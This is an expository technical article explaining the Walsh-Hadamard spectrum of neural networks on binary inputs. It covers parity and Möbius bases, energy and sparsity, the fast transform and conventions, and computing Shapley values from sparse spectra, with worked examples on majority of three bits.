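# Reading what a neural network computes from its sparse Walsh-Hadamard spectrum

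## What is the Walsh-Hadamard spectrum of a network?

The Walsh-Hadamard spectrum of a neural network with n binary inputs is a list of 2^n weights, one for every subset of the inputs. Each weight multiplies the parity of the inputs in its subset, and the weighted parities add up exactly to the network's output. The spectrum holds the same information as a table of the network's outputs on all 2^n possible input strings, but organizes it by subset of inputs instead of by input string. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, are interested in the spectrum because sometimes only a few of the weights are large, and those few give a short description of how the output depends on the inputs.

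In a textbook on the analysis of Boolean functions, O'Donnell (2021) traces the mathematics behind the spectrum to Walsh, who in 1923 introduced a family of functions that take only the values 1 and −1. According to the same book, Muller was apparently the first to use the coefficients on Boolean functions, in a 1954 classification of functions of four bits. Hadamard's name is included because the computation uses Hadamard matrices, which have entries 1 and −1 and mutually perpendicular rows. Many papers call the same thing the "Fourier spectrum" or "Fourier-Walsh transform".

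### A network as a function on the Boolean cube

We write each of a network's n inputs as +1 or −1, so an input string x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is a corner of an n-dimensional cube. The set of all 2^n strings, {−1,1}^n, is called the Boolean cube. A network with a single real output, such as a predicted brightness or the score of one class, assigns a real number f(x) to each corner. The network's spectrum depends only on these numbers.

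A network's spectrum can contain far fewer numbers than its list of weights. In one experiment in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2023) trained networks with ten binary inputs, hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, and one output. Such a network has 12,221 weights and biases, but the function it computes on the cube has only 1,024 values, one for each corner. Two networks with quite different weights have the same spectrum if their outputs agree at every corner, so the spectrum contains no separate information about the hidden layers. A network with several outputs has one spectrum for each.

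Many kinds of data can be represented as binary inputs. In protein data, an input can record whether a mutation is present at a given site. Gorji and colleagues use measurements of a fluorescent protein with 13 such sites, which makes 8,192 variants, and of another with 236. They also turn 14 settings of a graphics-processor program into 40 binary inputs, one for each option of each setting. In physics, an input can be a spin that points up or down, and in image research it can be a pixel thresholded to black or white. Researchers can also create binary inputs by keeping or removing each word of a prompt, or by switching chosen neurons inside a network on and off and treating the rest of the network as a function of the switches.

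*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) goes further and treats all networks this way, since computers store every variable as a finite string of bits. This is enough for the paper's theorems but much less helpful for reading a spectrum, because a single bit from the middle of a stored decimal number has no meaning on its own, and a combination of such bits is even harder to interpret.

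### Parities and the expansion theorem

Take a subset S of the inputs. Its parity function is the product of the inputs in S:

χ_S(x) = product of x_i over all i in S.

The parity χ_S is +1 if an even number of the inputs in S equal −1, and −1 if an odd number do. The empty subset gives a product with no factors, so χ_∅ is the constant 1 by convention. The subset S is called the frequency of the parity, and we can also write it as a string of n zeros and ones with a 1 for each input in S. The term "frequency" comes from ordinary Fourier analysis. It fits because flipping any input in S changes the sign of χ_S, so a parity over many inputs oscillates more across the cube than a parity over few. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral methods* that the parity of all n bits changes whenever any single bit flips.

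The coefficient of f at S is the average, over the whole cube, of the output times the parity:

f̂(S) = 2^−n · Σ_x f(x) χ_S(x).

The expansion theorem states that every real-valued function on the cube is the sum of its parities weighted by these coefficients,

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x),

and that no other choice of weights gives f. The theorem needs no assumption about smoothness, architecture or training.

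The proof is a counting argument. A function on the cube is a list of 2^n real numbers, so these functions form a vector space of dimension 2^n. The inner product of two functions f and g is the average of f(x)g(x) over the cube. In the product of two parities χ_S and χ_T, any input in both S and T appears squared and drops out, because x_i² = 1. The product is therefore the parity of the inputs in exactly one of S and T. If S and T differ, there is at least one such input, and flipping it pairs each corner where the product is +1 with a corner where it is −1, so the average is zero. If S = T, the product is 1 everywhere, so its average is 1.

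The parities are therefore perpendicular to one another and have length one. This makes them linearly independent, and since there are 2^n of them in a space of dimension 2^n, they form a basis. The weights therefore exist and are unique. Taking the inner product of both sides of the expansion with χ_S removes every term except f̂(S), which gives the averaging formula.

O'Donnell also gives a more hands-on route. For each corner a, the product

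(1 + a₁x₁)/2 · (1 + a₂x₂)/2 ⋯ (1 + aₙxₙ)/2

equals 1 at x = a and 0 at all other corners. Multiply it by f(a), add over all corners, and the sum agrees with f on the whole cube. If one multiplies out the brackets, each corner contributes 2^−n f(a)χ_S(a) to the term in χ_S, and the total is the same average as before. The result is a polynomial in which no variable has a power above one, a multilinear polynomial.

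So far there is no saving at all: 2^n outputs go in and 2^n coefficients come out.

### Majority of three bits

The smallest example with some structure is the function that outputs whichever of +1 and −1 occurs more often among x₁, x₂ and x₃. To find a coefficient, we multiply the output by the parity at each of the eight corners and average the products. The output differs from x₁, for example, only at the two corners where x₂ and x₃ outvote x₁, so f · x₁ is positive at six corners and negative at two. The table gives these counts for four of the parities, starting with the constant parity of the empty set.

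| Product | Corners where it is positive | Corners where it is negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| f · χ_∅ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| f · x₁ | 6 | 2 | 1/2 |
| f · x₁x₂ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| f · x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | 6 | −1/2 |

The function treats its inputs alike, so x₂ and x₃ also have coefficient 1/2 and the other two pairs also have coefficient 0. Hence

f(x) = x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₃/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2.

The three single-input terms add up to 3/2 in size when all inputs agree and 1/2 when the vote is two against one. The last term, the parity of all three inputs, subtracts 1/2 from the size in the unanimous case and adds 1/2 in the split case, so the size is 1 in both.

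### Energy, degree and sparsity

Square the expansion and average it over the cube. The cross terms vanish, since different parities are perpendicular, and what remains is Parseval's identity:

average of f(x)² = Σ_S f̂(S)².

For majority, the left side is 1 because the output is always +1 or −1, and the right side is 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The energy of a set of frequencies is the sum of the squared coefficients in that set. (O'Donnell calls it Fourier weight, which could be confused with the weights of a network.) For a network with a real-valued output, the total energy is the average squared output, which need not be 1, so fractions of the total are easier to compare than raw energies.

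The degree of a frequency is the number of inputs in it. Majority has 3/4 of its energy at degree one and 1/4 at degree three. The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012), which share their title with the textbook, mistakenly give 1/2 for both. The three degree-one coefficients are each 1/2, so their squares sum to 3/4.

The degree of a function is the largest degree at which it has a non-zero coefficient, so majority has degree three. Zhang and colleagues measure a function's complexity by its degree, and for functions with several outputs they add up the degrees of the outputs. For a network trained on real data, the distribution of energy over degrees is more informative than the degree itself, because training almost never leaves a coefficient at exactly zero, and one tiny coefficient on the set of all inputs makes the degree n.

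The support of f is the set of frequencies with non-zero coefficients. In the strict sense, a spectrum is sparse if its support has only a small number k of members. Sparsity in this sense is easily lost. An exercise in O'Donnell shows that if a function of n ≥ 2 bits with outputs 0 and 1 takes the value 1 on an odd number of corners, all 2^n of its coefficients are non-zero.

A function of ten inputs that copies x₁ has one frequency in its support. Flipping the sign of its output at one of the 1,024 corners moves each coefficient by 2/1,024, which puts all 1,024 frequencies in the support. But the coefficient of x₁ is still 0.998 and holds 99.6% of the energy, while each of the others is about 0.002 in size. Calling this spectrum dense would be misleading, so for networks, "sparse" usually means that a few coefficients hold nearly all the energy.

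Energy is the right quantity for that definition because it measures the error from discarding coefficients. Episkoposian (2026), in *Walsh Analysis in the Twenty-First Century*, notes that if the discarded coefficients have energy ε, the shortened sum differs from the function by a mean squared error of ε. The best k terms to keep, by this measure, are therefore those with the k largest coefficients. Dropping x₁x₂x₃/2 from majority gives a mean squared error of 1/4, and in this case the squared error is 1/4 at every corner.

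### The fast Walsh-Hadamard transform

Computing each coefficient from the averaging formula takes about 2^n additions, and there are 2^n coefficients, so the direct method needs about 2^(2n) additions. O'Donnell credits a much faster method to Lechner. If a function of one input has the value a at +1 and b at −1, its two coefficients are (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. The method extends this step to n inputs by taking each input in turn, pairing the entries in the function's table of values that differ only in that input, and replacing each pair with its sum and difference. After n rounds, dividing every entry by 2^n gives the spectrum.

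For majority the rounds look as follows, with + and − standing for inputs of +1 and −1.

| Input string | f | after x₃ | after x₂ | after x₁ | divided by 8 | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | ∅ |
| + + − | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | {3} |
| + − + | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | {2} |
| + − − | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | {2,3} |
| − + + | 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 1/2 | {1} |
| − + − | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | {1,3} |
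| − − + | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | {1,2} |
| − − − | −1 | 0 | 2 | −4 | −1/2 | {1,2,3} |

The first round replaces each pair of neighbours in the column with their sum and difference, so 1 and 1 become 2 and 0, and the next pair, 1 and −1, becomes 0 and 2. The second round does the same for entries two rows apart, and the third for entries four rows apart. The two rows in a pair differ at one input. The sum goes to the row with a plus at that input, and the difference goes to the row with a minus. Each row stands for an input string at the start, and at the end it stands for a frequency, the set of positions where that string has a minus.

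Each round takes 2^n additions or subtractions, so the whole transform takes n · 2^n. For majority, that is 24 operations, compared with 64 for the direct method. For n = 10, the numbers are 10,240 and a little over a million. Gorji and colleagues instead multiply by the full Hadamard matrix, because a graphics processor does that quickly and gradients pass through it easily. Both methods require first running the network on all 2^n inputs, which is easy for ten inputs but infeasible for the 236 sites of the larger protein.

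### Conventions and how to convert them

Notation often differs between papers on this subject, so a coefficient copied from one to another can be wrong by a large factor. Below, inputs are +1 and −1, and coefficients are averages over the cube.

Many authors write the inputs as bits b_i equal to 0 or 1. The usual translation, x_i = 1 − 2b_i, sends 0 to +1 and 1 to −1, so the parity becomes (−1) raised to the number of ones among the chosen bits. Every coefficient stays the same. If an author codes "mutation present" as 1, it corresponds to −1. The opposite translation changes the sign of only the odd-degree coefficients. Replacing a ±1 output f with the bit (1 − f)/2 multiplies every coefficient except the one at the empty set by −1/2.

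A different thing happens if one expands f in products of the bits themselves. The product of the b_i over a set T is 1 only when all those bits are 1, so this is an expansion in logical ANDs, and its weights are called Möbius coefficients. Substituting x_i = 1 − 2b_i in the formula for majority gives

f = 1 − 2(b₁b₂ + b₁b₃ + b₂b₃) + 4b₁b₂b₃.

The Möbius expansion has none of the three single-input terms, which hold 3/4 of the energy in the parity basis, and it has three pair terms whose coefficients are zero in the parity basis. In general, the Möbius coefficient at T is (−2)^|T| times the sum of f̂(S) over all S that contain T, where |T| is the number of inputs in T. The highest degree with a non-zero coefficient is the same in both expansions, but little else is, so "the interaction of inputs 1 and 2" is not a well-defined number until the basis is fixed.

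The last difference is scale. Episkoposian distinguishes three versions of the transform, and the table gives each with its values for majority.

| Scaling | Factor before Σ_x f(x)χ_S(x) | Coefficient of x₁ in majority | Sum of squares for majority | To get the average version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unnormalised | 1 | 4 | 64 | divide by 2^n |
| unitary | 1/√(2^n) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 8 | divide by √(2^n) |
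| average | 2^−n | 1/2 | 1 | already done |

Gorji and colleagues and Belis and colleagues both use the unitary version. It has the advantage of preserving the Euclidean length of the list of outputs, but a function's coefficients grow when one adds inputs that do nothing, which is a drawback. With n = 10, the conversion factor is √1,024 = 32, so a coefficient of 1 in those papers is 1/32 here. Ratios between coefficients and each coefficient's fraction of the energy are the same in all three versions.

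Papers occasionally mix these conventions. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) applies the same expansion to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Its appendix defines the inner product as 2^n times the average and then calls the parities orthonormal. With that factor, each parity has squared length 2^n, so the parities are orthonormal only if the factor is left out.

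## What does a large coefficient say about the network?

A coefficient measures how closely the network's output follows one parity when every input string is equally likely. Suppose the output is always +1 or −1. The product f(x)χ_S(x) is then +1 where the output equals the parity and −1 where it differs, so

f̂(S) = (fraction of corners where f = χ_S) − (fraction where f ≠ χ_S).

A coefficient of 0.5 means the network's output and the parity agree on 75% of inputs. A coefficient of 0 means they agree on 50%, as expected by chance, and −0.5 means they agree on 25%.

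For a real-valued output, the coefficient at a non-empty S is the covariance of the output with the parity, because the parity averages to zero. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the output gives the correlation coefficient. The coefficient at the empty set is the mean output. O'Donnell shows that the squares of all the other coefficients sum to the output's variance, so the squared correlation is the share of that variance that belongs to the one parity. All of this holds for uniformly random inputs, and the correlation can be quite different over the inputs that a network receives in practice.

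### How large is large?

At one extreme, a network that computes the parity of k of its inputs has a coefficient of 1 at that set of inputs. By Parseval's identity, the squared coefficients sum to 1, so all the others are zero. At the other extreme, a function that assigns +1 or −1 to each corner by a coin toss has coefficients that each have mean 0 and variance 2^−n, according to an exercise in O'Donnell. For ten inputs, their typical size is 1/32, or about 0.03.

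Another exercise shows that a function with outputs ±1 has at most one coefficient larger than 1/2 in size. If it had two, it would agree with each of two different parities (or their negatives) on more than three quarters of the cube. Those two would then agree with each other on more than half of the cube, but two different parities agree on exactly half. A coefficient above 1/2 therefore identifies the one parity that, up to sign, comes closest to the network. This limit doesn't apply to real-valued outputs. For example, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has total energy 1 and two coefficients of about 0.71.

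Majority of three bits is exactly on the boundary, with four coefficients of size 1/2. The coefficient at {1,2,3} is −1/2, so majority agrees with the negated parity of its inputs on six of the eight corners. But a single artificial neuron can compute majority without computing a parity, by adding the three inputs and outputting the sign of the sum. The sum has no interactions, and the degree-three term appears only when the neuron turns sums of 3 and 1 into the same output. For majority of five bits, the parity of all five inputs has coefficient 3/8, the same as each single input.

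A large coefficient of high degree can therefore be a side effect of a cut-off at the output. Expanding the network's score instead of its decision removes this last cut-off. In a test on film reviews, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) expands the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score before the network turns it into a probability. Cut-offs in the hidden layers still affect this score.

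### Main effects, interactions and influence

The coefficients are also familiar from the design of experiments. In a full factorial experiment, a researcher sets each of n factors to a high or a low level and measures the outcome for all 2^n combinations. The main effect of factor i is the average outcome at its high level minus the average at its low level. If +1 stands for high, this equals 2f̂({i}). The factor of 2 appears because each average is over half the runs, while the formula for f̂({i}) divides by all 2^n. The interaction of factors 1 and 2 is half the difference between the effect of factor 1 when factor 2 is high and its effect when factor 2 is low. This equals 2f̂({1,2}). Likewise, the interaction of a larger set S of factors is 2f̂(S).

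In these terms, majority has three main effects of 1, no pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction of −1. The zero for the pairs needs some care. Write the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ as the second difference

f(+,+) − f(+,−) − f(−,+) + f(−,−),

with x₃ held fixed. For x₃ = +1 it is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, and for x₃ = −1 it is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. The first two inputs do interact, whatever the third one is, but the two interactions have opposite signs and average to zero. The change of sign shows up one degree higher, in the coefficient (−2 − 2)/8 = −1/2 at {1,2,3}. So a zero coefficient at a pair of inputs means only that their joint effects cancel over the settings of the rest.

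Main effects can vanish in the same way. In a parity of two or more inputs, flipping any one of them always changes the output, but half of the changes go up and half go down, so every main effect is zero. Influence avoids this cancellation. The influence of input i is the probability that flipping it in a random string changes the output, and it equals the energy of all frequencies that contain i:

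Inf_i(f) = sum of f̂(S)² over all S containing i.

The proof, which O'Donnell gives, uses a discrete version of the derivative. Let D_i f(x) be half the difference between the output with x_i set to +1 and the output with x_i set to −1. For an output of ±1, D_i f is ±1 wherever flipping x_i changes the output and 0 everywhere else, so the average of its square is the influence. Now apply D_i to the expansion of f, one parity at a time. A parity without x_i gives zero, since changing x_i does nothing to it. A parity with x_i gives the parity of the remaining inputs in S. Hence

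D_i f(x) = sum of f̂(S) χ_{S∖{i}}(x) over all S containing i.

The sets S∖{i} are all different, so by Parseval's identity the average square equals the sum of the f̂(S)², which completes the proof. For real-valued outputs, influence is defined as the average of (D_i f)², and the formula still holds.

For majority, each input has influence 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, from the frequencies {i} and {1,2,3}. The average of D_i f, without squaring, is f̂({i}), half the main effect. If raising an input never lowers the output, as in majority, D_i f is never negative, and for outputs of ±1 the influence then equals f̂({i}). In a parity the two differ as much as possible, with f̂({i}) = 0 and an influence of 1. Influence is the safer test of whether the output depends on an input, because it is zero only if flipping the input never changes the output. However, it doesn't show which other inputs are involved.

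### AND and parity in each other's basis

Many joint effects in practice look more like an AND than a parity, as when an output rises only if several conditions all hold. Take k bits b_i with values 0 and 1, related to the inputs by x_i = 1 − 2b_i. Their AND is the product b₁b₂⋯b_k. Since b_i = (1 − x_i)/2,

AND = 2^−k · (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)⋯(1 − x_k) = 2^−k · Σ_S (−1)^|S| χ_S(x),

where S runs over all subsets of the k inputs. The AND therefore has 2^k coefficients, all of the same size 2^−k, with a minus sign at odd degrees. For ten bits there are 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024. No short list approximates them well, since with equal sizes, keeping half of the coefficients keeps exactly half of the energy. In the AND basis, the same function has a single term with weight 1.

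For a parity the situation is reversed. Writing it in bits gives

χ_S(x) = product of (1 − 2b_i) over i in S = Σ_T (−2)^|T| · (product of b_i over i in T),

where T runs over all subsets of S. If the parity has outputs 0 and 1 like the AND, it is (1 − χ_S)/2. The constant cancels and 2^k − 1 terms remain, with weights (−2)^(|T|−1). The parity of two bits, for example, is b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂. For ten bits, there are 1,023 terms, and the weights run from 1 for each single bit to −512 for all ten together. If all ten bits are 1, every term contributes, and weights whose sizes add up to 29,524 cancel to give an output of 0.

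| Function of ten bits, output 0 or 1 | Non-zero coefficients in the parity basis | Non-zero coefficients in the AND basis |
|---|---|---|
| copy of one bit | 2 | 1 |
| parity of all ten | 2 | 1,023 |
| AND of all ten | 1,024 | 1 |
| OR of all ten | 1,024 | 1,023 |

Whether a network has "few interactions" thus depends on the basis as well as the network. A network that only checks whether ten conditions all hold can have about a thousand coefficients of similar size, which a researcher might mistake for evidence of a very complicated computation.

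Energy can mislead in the opposite direction. With outputs coded as ±1, the ten-bit AND becomes 1 − 2·AND, and its coefficient at the empty set is 0.998, with 99.6% of the energy. This spectrum is very sparse by the usual definition, but only because the function is constant on all corners except one. Each of the ten inputs has an influence of 1/512. The spectrum no longer looks sparse if we leave out the empty set and measure shares of the variance, because the variance is spread evenly over the other 1,023 frequencies.

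### Converting between the bases

Recall that the Möbius coefficient m(T) is (−2)^|T| times the sum of f̂(S) over all S containing T. Expanding each AND into parities gives the way back:

f̂(S) = (−1)^|S| · (sum of 2^−|T| m(T) over all T containing S).

Majority has Möbius coefficients of −2 at each pair and 4 at the triple. The formula correctly gives −2/4 + 4/8 = 0 for a pair and −(−2/4 − 2/4 + 4/8) = 1/2 for a single input.

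A more direct comparison starts from the outputs. At any string of bits, f is the sum of the m(T) over those sets T whose bits are all 1. If every bit is 0, only m(∅) is left. Turning on bit 1 alone adds m({1}), and turning on bits 1 and 2 together adds m({1}), m({2}) and m({1,2}). Hence

m({1,2}) = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), with all other bits at 0.

The Möbius coefficient of {1,2} is the second difference from the factorial experiment with all other inputs at 0, so it describes the effect of adding the two inputs to an empty background. The parity coefficient f̂({1,2}) is a quarter of the same difference averaged over all backgrounds, so it describes the effect of changing the two inputs in a random background. For majority, the difference is −2 when the third bit is 0 and +2 when it is 1, so the Möbius coefficient is −2 and the parity coefficient is 0.

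Game theorists call Möbius coefficients Harsanyi dividends, as *SPEX* (2025), a paper on interactions in language models, notes in an appendix of conversion formulas. The second difference averaged over all backgrounds is their Banzhaf interaction index. This index equals 4f̂({1,2}) for a pair and (−2)^|S| f̂(S) in general. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) also works out how the Fourier, Möbius and Banzhaf versions relate.

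The choice of basis matters much less at low degree. An AND of d inputs is a weighted sum of 2^d parities, and a parity of d inputs is a weighted sum of at most 2^d ANDs, so a function of degree d with s terms in one basis has at most s · 2^d terms in the other. That factor is 4 for pairs and 1,024 for ten inputs. The degree itself does not depend on the choice. In an exercise, O'Donnell characterizes functions of degree at most d, without reference to a basis, as sums of functions that each depend on at most d inputs. Whether a network has joint effects of more than three inputs is therefore a property of the network alone, while whether it has only five interactions also depends on the basis.

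### The case for ANDs

The main argument for the AND basis is that it matches the way many systems work. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, give hypergraphs as an example. A hypergraph is a set of points and a collection of groups of those points, called hyperedges. Let each bit record whether a point is present, and let f be the number of hyperedges with all their points present. Each hyperedge contributes one AND, so a hypergraph with 100 hyperedges of ten points each has 100 Möbius coefficients, but its parity expansion can have around 100,000. Erginbas and colleagues test their method on hypergraphs from digital circuits and metabolic networks. They also give the example of cooperative games, in which a group of players earns something only if all its members take part.

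An AND term is also easy to put into words, such as "if these three words are all present, add 0.4 to the score". A parity term would be "add 0.4 if an even number of these three words is missing, and subtract 0.4 otherwise", and hardly anyone would accept that as an explanation. *Learning to Understand* (2024) claims in its abstract that the Möbius coefficients of many real-world functions are sparse and of low degree. It also claims that in several examples, sparse Möbius expansions represent the function up to twice as faithfully as Shapley or Banzhaf values with the same number of terms. But Shapley and Banzhaf values score single inputs, so the comparison is better evidence for including interactions than for choosing ANDs over parities.

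### The case for parities

Unlike parities, ANDs are not perpendicular. An AND of three bits and an AND of two of those bits are both 1 on many of the same strings, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.71. Erginbas and colleagues point out that this overlap rules out the standard methods for recovering a sparse list of coefficients from a few measurements.

The overlap also affects how far we can trust the result. Suppose we fit a simple function g to a network f. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared error over the cube is the sum of the squared errors in all the parity coefficients. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, no parity coefficient can be off by more than 0.01. Butler and colleagues rely on this when they treat a faithful fit as evidence that the coefficients are accurate. The same bound does not hold for Möbius coefficients. If g matches f except that it lacks a parity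 of ten inputs with coefficient 0.01, its output is wrong by 0.01 at every corner, which may be too little to notice. But its Möbius coefficient for those ten inputs is wrong by 0.01 · 2^10 = 10.24.

Parities also treat the two values of an input alike. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 for every input only flips signs in the parity basis, but it can greatly increase the number of terms in the AND basis. For example, "none of the ten bits is 0" is a single AND term, but the swap turns it into "none of the ten bits is 1", which has 1,024 Möbius coefficients. This matters little if 0 clearly means absent. For a spin that points up or down, neither direction means absent, and physicists already describe such systems by averages of products of spins, called spin correlators. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues, 2026) expresses a network's decisions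 in these correlators. The product of two neighbouring spins, for example, is a parity that is +1 if they point the same way and −1 if they do not.

For a network whose structure is still unknown, the parity basis seems the better place to start because errors stay small there. Formulas from Butler and colleagues can then convert a sparse parity expansion into the popular scores for inputs and interactions. Because of the factor (−2)^|T|, however, high-degree Möbius coefficients converted from an approximate spectrum may be mostly error.

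Looking at the pattern of large coefficients can also help. An AND of a set of inputs has non-zero coefficients at that set and all its subsets, whereas a parity has one only at the full set. Butler and colleagues masked parts of the input to language models and found that when a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. ANDs would produce this pattern, but other functions would as well, so it is at most a hint that AND-like effects are common in these models.

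### Function and mechanism

A network can compute the majority of three inputs in many ways. One network adds the inputs and takes the sign. A second checks each of the three pairs for two votes of −1 and outputs −1 if it finds such a pair. A third has one hidden unit for each of the eight input strings and looks up the answer. All three have the same four coefficients of size 1/2, and none contains a parity detector, even though the coefficient at {1,2,3} is −1/2.

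Zhang and colleagues face the same limit in their theory of when networks recover the hidden variables behind their data. Because a function has the same degree however it is computed, they introduce a second measure, the realization degree, which adds up the degrees of the successive stages of a computation. The parity of four inputs has realization degree 4 when computed in one step. A two-stage version first computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, each of degree 2, and then multiplies the results, which adds another 2, for a total of 6. Both versions have a single coefficient of 1 at {1,2,3,4}. Calculating the realization degree requires knowing the intermediate stages, which the spectrum of the final output does not contain.

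Ignoring the mechanism is sometimes an advantage. Two training runs can end with weights that look unrelated, but comparing their spectra shows directly whether the networks depend on the same combinations of inputs. Butler and colleagues describe asking which combinations of inputs matter as a precursor and complement to research on how a model computes with them.

The spectrum can reveal part of the mechanism if the binary inputs switch the network's internal components on and off. The outputs then depend on how the network divides its computation among those components, so two networks that compute the same function of the original data can have different spectra. Butler and colleagues apply this approach to attention heads, the transformer components that move information between positions in a text. A large coefficient for two heads means that the effect of removing one depends, on average,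 on whether the other is present, but it doesn't show what either head computes.

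## Why aim for a sparse spectrum?

A full spectrum is as long as the table of outputs it replaces, so it only helps if we can discard most of it. If the spectrum is sparse, we can do this and know how large an error it causes.

### The error of a shortened list

Let g be the sum of the terms we keep. Its mean squared error is the discarded energy, by Parseval's identity applied to f − g. We can estimate this error without knowing the omitted coefficients by running the network on random inputs and comparing its outputs with those of g.

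Papers usually report accuracy as R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the output. If the list includes the empty set, R² is the share of the variance that the kept coefficients account for.

For a network with outputs ±1, the error also limits how often the shortened list gives the wrong sign. Wherever the sign of g differs from f, g is at least 1 away from f, so the squared error there is at least 1. If the discarded energy is 0.01, the sign of g is therefore wrong on at most 1% of inputs. The actual fraction can be much lower. For example, dropping the degree-three term from majority discards an energy of 1/4, but the sign of the remaining sum is right at every corner.

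However, the average error over the cube can be small even when the error on rare inputs is large. Suppose a network adds 1 to its output only when ten particular inputs all equal −1. This happens at one corner in 1,024, so leaving out the effect adds a mean squared error of about 0.001. If the output has variance 1, a list that misses the effect can still reach an R² of 0.999. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a network has no hidden trigger. The error at any single corner is at most the sum of the omitted coefficients' absolute values, but this sum can be large even when their energy is tiny.

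### Comparing two models

The transform is linear, since each coefficient is an average of outputs with fixed signs. The coefficient of f − h at S is therefore f̂(S) − ĥ(S), and subtracting two spectra gives the spectrum of the difference between two models. Take majority of three bits and a second model that copies x₁. Their difference is

−x₁/2 + x₂/2 + x₃/2 − x₁x₂x₃/2,

which has energy 1. This agrees with a direct count, because the models disagree on two of the eight corners, and each disagreement has a squared size of 4. The list also shows where the difference comes from: majority depends less on x₁ alone, and more on the other two inputs and the three-way interaction.

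A researcher could compare a network before and after further training in this way. If each version has k coefficients, the difference has at most 2k. If the lists are approximate, the errors in both carry over to the difference. Two lists that each have a mean squared error of 0.01 have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, so their difference can have a root-mean-square error of up to 0.2. A smaller change between the models could be an artefact of the approximation.

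### Shapley values from coefficients

Many explanation methods give each input one score for its part in a particular output. Shapley values, a popular choice, come from game theory, where Shapley proposed them in 1952 as a fair way to divide a reward among players who cooperate. Let v(C) be the reward that a group C of players would earn. If the players join one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of player i is the average change in the reward when i joins:

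φ_i = sum of |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! · (v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)) over all groups C without i.

The fraction with factorials is the probability that exactly the members of C join before i.

For a network, the players are the inputs. *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) explains the output at a string x\* using interventional SHAP, a common version of Shapley values. The reward v(C) is the network's output when the inputs in C take their values from x\* and the rest take theirs from a background example z, averaged over a set of such examples. The sum over C has 2^(n−1) terms, so most methods estimate it by sampling and start again for every x\*.

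The paper's method, FourierShap, approximates the network once by a sparse spectrum, using an algorithm that needs only query access. For each x\*, it then applies an exact formula for the Shapley values of a parity.

One can derive this formula by starting at z and changing the inputs to their values in x\* one by one, in random order. Let m be the number of inputs in S at which z and x\* differ. Only these inputs affect χ_S, and each of them flips its sign. The first flip changes the parity by −2χ_S(z), the second changes it back, and so on. Each of the m inputs is equally likely to come first, second or in any other place. If m is even, the positive and negative changes cancel on average. If m is odd, there is one change of −2χ_S(z) left over, and each of the m inputs gets

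φ_i(χ_S) = −2χ_S(z) / m.

All other inputs get 0. Since Shapley values are linear in the network's output, we multiply these values by f̂(S), sum over the frequencies and average over the background examples. For k coefficients and B background examples, this takes on the order of n · B · k operations.

For majority at x\* = (+1, +1, +1), with z = (−1, −1, −1) as the only background example, each single-input term contributes 2 · 1/2 = 1 to its own input's Shapley value. The degree-three term contributes 2/3 · (−1/2) = −1/3 to each input's Shapley value. The three Shapley values are therefore 2/3 each, and they add up to 2, the difference between the outputs at x\* and z.

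The formula becomes simpler still if the background consists of the whole cube. Averaging over an unfixed input removes every parity that contains it, so χ_S only contributes to v once all its inputs have joined. Each input in S is equally likely to be the last, which gives

φ_i = sum of f̂(S) χ_S(x\*) / |S| over all S containing i.

Shapley values split each term of the expansion equally among its inputs. If we drop some terms, the error in φ_i is the sum of the dropped terms that contain input i, each divided by its degree. The mean square of this error over random x\* is therefore at most the discarded energy. *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for inputs that are independent but not necessarily uniform, and that can have more than two values.

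### How well FourierShap works

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause tested FourierShap on four datasets, but only two of the models were neural networks, each with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. One predicted the brightness of Entacmaea, the fluorescent protein with 13 sites, and the other predicted the performance of the graphics-processor program with 40 binary inputs. The other two were collections of decision trees, one for the protein GB1, with 80 binary inputs, and one for the larger fluorescent protein, with 236.

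The distinction matters because trees are sparse by construction. A tree that first splits on x_i is equal to

(1 + x_i)/2 · (left branch) + (1 − x_i)/2 · (right branch),

so it has at most twice as many coefficients as its two branches together. A tree of depth d therefore has at most about 4^d coefficients, and ten trees of depth five have at most about 10,000, even with 236 inputs. For the tree models, the approximation eventually became perfect as the researchers allowed more coefficients.

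Networks have no such guarantee. Gorji and colleagues argue that networks tend towards functions of low degree, and that such functions have few coefficients. The second step is weak when there are many inputs. With 236 inputs, about 2.2 million of the 2^236 frequencies have degree three or less, which is a tiny fraction but still a large number. The case that networks have sparse spectra therefore depends mostly on measurements.

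The paper measures the time taken to compute Shapley values relative to KernelShap, a standard sampling method. FourierShap was 10 to 10,000 times faster than LinRegShap, a variant of KernelShap with less sampling noise, on all four models. On the two networks, it was 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLift and more accurate, even though DeepLift uses the activations inside the network. The closest competitor was FastShap, which trains a second network to output Shapley values directly. At similar speeds, FourierShap was more accurate in three of the four settings. Keeping more coefficients makes FourierShap predictably slower and more accurate, while making the FastShap network deeper did not reliably help.

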